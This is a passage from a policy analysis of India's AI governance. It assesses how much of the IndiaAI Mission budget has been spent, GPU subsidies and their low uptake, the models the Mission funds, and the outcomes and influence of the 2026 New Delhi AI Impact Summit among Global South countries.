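The government released ₹400.94 crore in the first two years, or 3.9% of the outlay. Spending the outlay evenly over five years would have meant releasing 40% by then, about ₹4,150 crore. But a new programme has to hold tenders and choose projects before it can pay anyone, so the revised estimates, which the government sets when most of the year is over, are a fairer standard. MeitY missed those as well, with releases of 13% of the revised figure in the first year and 47% in the second.

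MeitY will now find it very hard to spend the whole outlay on time. If it uses all of its ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, it will have spent about 13.5% of the outlay after three years, leaving roughly ₹9,000 crore for the last two.

The Takshashila Institution describes more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidies as "disbursed", with over 85% going to developers of Indian generative models. This cannot be literally true, because the government had released only ₹400.94 crore for the entire Mission by March 2026. The larger figure is most likely the value of the subsidies MeitY had sanctioned, which it pays out as developers use their computing time.

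Officials have defended the lower budget as deliberate, and the way the Mission pays for computing partly supports them. Private companies buy the processors and the government subsidises approved users, so the government does not need large sums at the start. Low prices also keep its bill down. But this defence doesn't explain why the government planned to spend ₹2,000 crore in 2025–26 and then released less than a fifth of it, since it would have known how the subsidy worked when it drew up that budget.

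MeitY has also underspent on its semiconductor and display incentives. Roy and Kushe point out that the government cut their funding from ₹7,000 crore to about ₹4,300 crore between the budget and revised estimates. The ministry blamed a young industry and companies that failed to meet its conditions. MeitY seems better at getting large programmes approved than at predicting how quickly the money can be used.

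### Cheap processors, too few users

The Mission's clearest success is the price of computing. By August 2026, it had brought in more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and offered them to Indian startups and researchers for about ₹65 an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The first bidding round had supplied 18,693. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the latest round would add 10,000. Even if all of these are additional to the 38,000, the total will be less than half the government's target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

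Missing that target may not matter much, because India isn't using the processors it has. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The government therefore plans to let the suppliers sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial rates, as the suppliers had requested so they could stay profitable. The plan is a sensible way to keep the processors in use, but it means that a programme meant to relieve a shortage of computing in India now needs foreign customers.

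In August, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that MeitY had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would occupy 38,000 GPUs for only ten days, which is very little for ordinary startups and researchers to share. Total use must be higher, because the figure probably leaves out the companies building large models. At the average winning bid of about ₹115 an hour, 9.3 million hours would cost ₹107 crore, less than a tenth of the reported subsidies.

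MeitY has also changed how it pays for GPU time. Officials say that in the latest bidding round the government will buy five years' worth from the winners and allocate it as people apply. This should reassure suppliers and their investors, but it moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to the taxpayer. Buying every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years at ₹115 per GPU-hour would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's outlay, though the actual bill will depend on the chips and the terms. Either way, the purchase could largely eliminate the Mission's underspending even if many of the GPUs went unused.

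The new terms also strengthen Sahdev's case against heavy computing subsidies. He argues that competition makes computing cheaper every year and that the chips are outdated within a few years. His argument is much stronger against a five-year purchase when demand is already low than against the earlier rounds, when suppliers carried much of that risk, or against subsidies for startups that need to train a model today.

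### Models and data

In August, Prasada told Parliament that the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. According to ANI, the models launched include two from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and others from Gnani.AI for speech, BharatGen for Indian languages and Avataar AI for video.

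These are real products, and it would be unfair to dismiss them for trailing the best American and Chinese systems. The Takshashila Institution explains that the funded models are largely meant to let people use services in their own languages, by text or speech. They are better judged by how many people use them and whether they work well in languages such as Santali or Maithili. ANI's account of the reply has no figures on either, but it does report that hackathons and innovation challenges led to 62 prototypes and that public bodies had deployed 20 AI solutions. Prasada also cited a Stanford ranking that put India third in the world for AI vibrancy, but a ranking of the whole country is weak evidence of what one programme achieved.

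Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Mission's priorities. Roy and Kushe think it spreads its money too thinly across everything from chips to skills. The Takshashila Institution finds that computing takes over 40% of the planned budget and most of the spending so far, while the other parts get little attention. These criticisms can both be partly right, because the Mission plans to work in seven areas but has spent mainly on computing. Sahdev would rather it fund data, because India's many languages are an advantage that nobody else will develop for it.

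MeitY has begun to address AI developers' need for data, mainly by means other than funding. On 31 October 2026 Krishnan launched the Handbook on Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI Training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). The handbook is meant to give developers wider access to good datasets while protecting privacy and intellectual property and leaving institutions in control of their data (webindia123, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026).

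That control could matter a great deal for public data. Roy and Kushe report that in March MeitY effectively told central and state governments to keep most non-classified data on government-owned or sovereign cloud systems. Startups will need a way to train on this data without removing it from those systems, and the handbook could help. But the handbook was only five weeks old in early December, and it will have achieved something when a hospital or state department lets a developer use its records.

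### Do other regulators follow MeitY?

The seven principles in the Guidelines are the best evidence that MeitY influences other regulators, but MeitY's committee adapted them from those of a regulator, the Reserve Bank.

The telecom regulator, TRAI, may now be following both. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that these also build on a set of seven principles, presumably the same ones. If so, MeitY usefully turned one regulator's list into a common vocabulary, and banks and phone companies would at least hear the same terms from their regulators.

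Shared principles are weak evidence of influence, however, because a regulator can adopt them with almost no effort, and TRAI could have taken them from the Reserve Bank. Stronger evidence would be a regulator changing its rules, or starting to collect reports of AI accidents, because MeitY or AIGEG had asked it to. There is no clear example of this yet. TRAI also published its draft while MeitY was still preparing a consultation paper, so telecom companies may have detailed AI guidance from their regulator before MeitY has asked the public what a general law should contain.

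## Has India shaped the AI agenda of the Global South?

India presents itself as a voice on AI for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. A government can influence others by bringing them together, by changing what they discuss, or by changing what they do. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another, since a country whose president attends a summit in New Delhi can still copy the European Union's AI law.

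India has been very good at bringing countries together to discuss AI. It has had some effect on what they discuss, although much of that change was under way before its AI summit in February 2026. There is little evidence yet that India has changed what other developing countries do about AI.

### The G20 and the Global Partnership on AI

India used its presidency of the G20 in 2023 to promote digital public infrastructure, shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange such as its own Aadhaar identity numbers and UPI payments network. In their New Delhi declaration that September, the G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for building these systems and India's plan for a global online repository of them. But they only took note of the One Future Alliance, which India hoped would bring technical help and funding to poorer countries, without promising money for it.

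India also chaired the Global Partnership on AI in 2024, which gave it a say among the rich democracies that made up most of the membership. The partnership was a poor platform for organising developing countries, since few of them belonged. At a meeting in New Delhi in December 2023, members' ministers made sustainable agriculture one of the group's priorities, which suited India and other farming countries. In July 2024 the members agreed to combine the partnership with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

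### What the New Delhi summit produced

The AI Impact Summit, which MeitY organised in February 2026, was a much bigger platform. It was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first in a developing country. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, reports about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government.

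In their comparison of the summits, they count 92 countries as endorsing the final declaration, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. This is slightly too high, because the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries in all, of which 90 are countries. That is still far more than the 58 countries that endorsed the Paris summit's statement in 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to join the Paris statement but endorsed the Delhi one. China also endorsed the Delhi declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

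Support from the Global South was less impressive. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did, and South Africa and Nigeria were not among them. The African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement, did not endorse this one. Support was stronger in Latin America, where Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Peru endorsed the declaration, and among India's South Asian neighbours, where only Pakistan and Afghanistan did not.

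Governments missing from the list did not necessarily object. There were 88 endorsers when the summit closed, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so a few governments were probably just slow. The Press Information Bureau says that over 100 countries engaged through the summit's working groups, though "engaged" could mean anything from drafting a text to attending a call. Even so, a summit intended to represent the Global South would have been more convincing with the support of Africa's two best-known economies.

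The table sets out the summit's main products, using the declaration itself and the account by Singh and colleagues.

| Product | Who backed it | What it asks for | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 90 countries and two organisations | Cooperation in seven areas, including skills, science and access to AI resources | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI | Publish anonymised findings on how people use their AI; improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures | Keep a voluntary promise |
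| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations | Wider access to basic AI resources, and support for local innovation | Nothing binding |
| Global AI Impact Commons | The declaration's endorsers "take note" of it | Share examples of AI projects that have worked | Nothing; contributing is voluntary |
| Trusted AI Commons | The endorsers "recognize" its development | Share tests, benchmarks and other technical tools | Nothing; contributing is voluntary |

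The company commitments are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published findings about how people use its products. But they may not have changed much. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released studies of this kind in 2025, so for them the promise largely meant continuing to do so. The promise to "strengthen" testing in different languages could be more useful to India and to countries with even less capacity to test models themselves, but it is so vague that a company could claim to have kept it by adding one more language.

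Vaishnaw told reporters that the idea of making AI resources available to everyone in society "has been accepted by all". This is true of the general principle, since the declaration's endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible. The charter is meant to turn that principle into a framework, but the endorsers only took note of it, which in diplomacy means acknowledging a text without agreeing to it. Only 25 governments and organisations endorsed the charter, even though it is also voluntary.

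Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), from Turkey, found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi Declaration. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many had hoped the summit would show middle powers how to shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to American and Chinese companies, but some of them left with mixed feelings.

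It would be unfair to criticise the Delhi summit simply because its outcomes were voluntary, since the earlier summits did not produce binding law either. Voluntary agreements can still lead to action. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release, and several countries later set up AI safety institutes. In Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and the governments that endorsed the declaration called for a network of those institutes. Delhi should be judged on whether the Commons and the charter lead to similar action.

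### Did India change the subject?

Singh and colleagues counted how often "AI safety" appears in each summit's declaration, and their count is the best evidence that the discussion has changed. The phrase appears 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, 14 times in Seoul's, 6 times in Paris's and not at all in Delhi's. The Delhi declaration instead has a section on "secure and trusted AI", and most of the rest is about spreading AI's benefits. Singh and colleagues argue that India gave the summits a new direction that "will be difficult to walk back".

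Word counts are a crude measure, because the declarations differ in length and a text can describe a danger under another name. But the Delhi declaration leaves out some of the substance of "safety" as well as the word. "Security" usually refers to attacks and misuse, whereas "safety" also covers systems that fail or act against their operators' wishes. The declaration does not mention loss of control over AI, which MeitY's own Guidelines had listed as a risk three months earlier.

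The largest fall in the count came at the Paris summit, a year before Delhi. France had already widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and inclusion. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name. By the time India drafted its declaration, two of the countries that had done most to put safety on the agenda were moving away from the word.

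India was not the first to put development at the centre of AI governance either. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, issued a statement on AI under Brazil's presidency. They called for "development-oriented" global governance that met the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South". D'Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS presidency, stressed that every country had a right to develop, use and benefit from AI, whatever its stage of development. The Brazilian text also listed safety among its aims, so development and safety did not have to compete.

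India widened support for priorities that Brazil had set out in a group without any Western members. It got the United States, Japan and the whole European Union to endorse a version of them. Singh and colleagues see this as success in "balancing divergent approaches to AI worldwide". That is partly fair, as getting the United States and China to endorse the same text on AI is not easy.

But India probably managed it partly by leaving out what the parties disagreed about. The "Safe and Trusted AI" working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration instead refers to "Secure and Trusted AI" and a "Trusted AI Commons", which is most likely the same project under a new name. At the summit, the United States stated its strong disagreement with any mechanism for governing AI globally. The declaration proposed no such mechanism, so the United States could still endorse it. Its endorsement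 is therefore weak evidence that India changed American policy. At least on safety, India seems to have moved closer to the American position rather than the other way round.

This matters for developing countries because they mostly use AI systems built by others, and few can afford to test them. One of the Carnegie India essays suggests discussing an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models for the whole world. Such an institution would give countries without a serious testing laboratory access to independent evaluations. A proposal like this would have served both the development and safety agendas, but the Delhi declaration contains nothing so ambitious.

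Non-Western commentators were often more enthusiastic than Western ones. EnterpriseAM, a business publication covering the Middle East and North Africa, wrote that New Delhi was offering the Global South a roadmap for building its own technology instead of just consuming American products. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* (2026) took the choice of host as a signal of who would shape the rules in the coming decades. The Vietnam News Agency, quoted in TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), considered the summit an important forum for discussing AI from a human-centred perspective, though Vietnam is not listed among the declaration's endorsers.

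The summit's results show little sign of EnterpriseAM's roadmap. The publication cites $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure, but that infrastructure is in India. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, account for $210 billion of the pledges that Singh and colleagues describe, spread over up to about nine years. Other announcements included a $15 billion Google hub and a data centre that Tata Consultancy Services would build with OpenAI. These projects may be good for India, but they give Kenya or Bolivia no computing power, and they hardly amount to independence from American technology.

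### What has followed since February 2026?

The Global AI Impact Commons is the summit's most direct attempt to change what governments do. It is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's results, its partners and what another country would need to repeat it. The idea is sensible, since a health ministry in one poor country may learn more from a cheap system that works in another than from the latest American model.

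Singh and colleagues are well disposed towards the Commons, and Carnegie India helped to build it. Yet they warn that it could become an unreliable archive without permanent staff, stable funding and regular updates. They also want it to include failed projects, which would improve it because a ministry cannot learn how often a type of project goes wrong if it sees only successes. They give no figures for how many governments have used the Commons, though they were writing only two months after the summit.

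Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms, is one example of an Indian system going abroad. It is being piloted in Africa, where some countries share India's common law tradition and courts can run it with modest resources. The pilot is promising but still some way from adoption. Credit for it belongs mainly to Adalat AI, because it appears to have begun independently of the Commons, which records it as part of Adalat AI's story.

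The Trusted AI Commons has produced less. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework for it among the summit's documents, but the framework is only a plan for sharing tests and tools. India's AI Safety Institute would be an obvious contributor, but it has little published work to share.

India's chairmanship of BRICS in 2026 gave it a good opportunity to build on the summit with other developing countries. When the group's foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, they congratulated India on hosting the summit, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). But they also acknowledged China's AI conference in Shanghai, and the text they promised to implement was the 2025 statement from Brazil's presidency. They also wanted AI to be "safe", a word India had left out of its own declaration in February.

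The BRICS leaders adopted another New Delhi declaration in September. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentions only a general recognition that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. This is weak evidence that the leaders ignored the Delhi AI summit, since a Chinese agency might not dwell on an Indian initiative. However, China takes over the BRICS presidency in 2027 and will have its own AI diplomacy to promote.

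India's role in the United Nations' talks is harder to judge. At the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a process that involved more than governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Delhi declaration gave India little to negotiate with there, since it proposes no global body or common rules.

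Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in June 2027. During a visit to New Delhi in October 2026, its president, Guy Parmelin, called India "a key partner" and promised continuity between the two summits, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). He also credited India with amplifying voices from the Global South, and said Switzerland would build on this through an international network for sharing computing and AI research. Visiting presidents tend to praise their hosts, but the network is at least a concrete example.

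The official plans suggest that Geneva will keep part of Delhi's agenda and restore some of what India removed. The two priorities in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) are prosperity and progress "for all", which is close to India's theme, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss Federal Council had said in June 2025, well before the Delhi summit, that a Geneva summit would be a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights. Participants in an early consultation on Geneva, described in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), asked for better access for developing countries and more cooperation among them. They also raised larger concerns, including military AI and surveillance.

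India is still involved in preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. In December 2026, the office of its Principal Scientific Adviser and the Swiss agency Swissnex held an official pre-summit meeting in Bengaluru on shared data, access to computing and data centres' energy use, according to IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026). All three subjects fit the Delhi agenda, although MeitY was not an organiser. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, so another non-Western host will have a chance to take up the question of access.

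Stronger evidence of Indian influence would be a foreign government writing India's seven principles into its own policy, or running a public service on an Indian language model. There is no clear case of either so far, though less than ten months have passed since the summit and less visible borrowing could easily go unnoticed. Roy and Kushe contrast India's ability to convene the world with its slow progress at home, which could discourage other governments from copying it. A government considering the IndiaAI Mission's cheap computing, for example, would first want to know why so many of the processors lack users.
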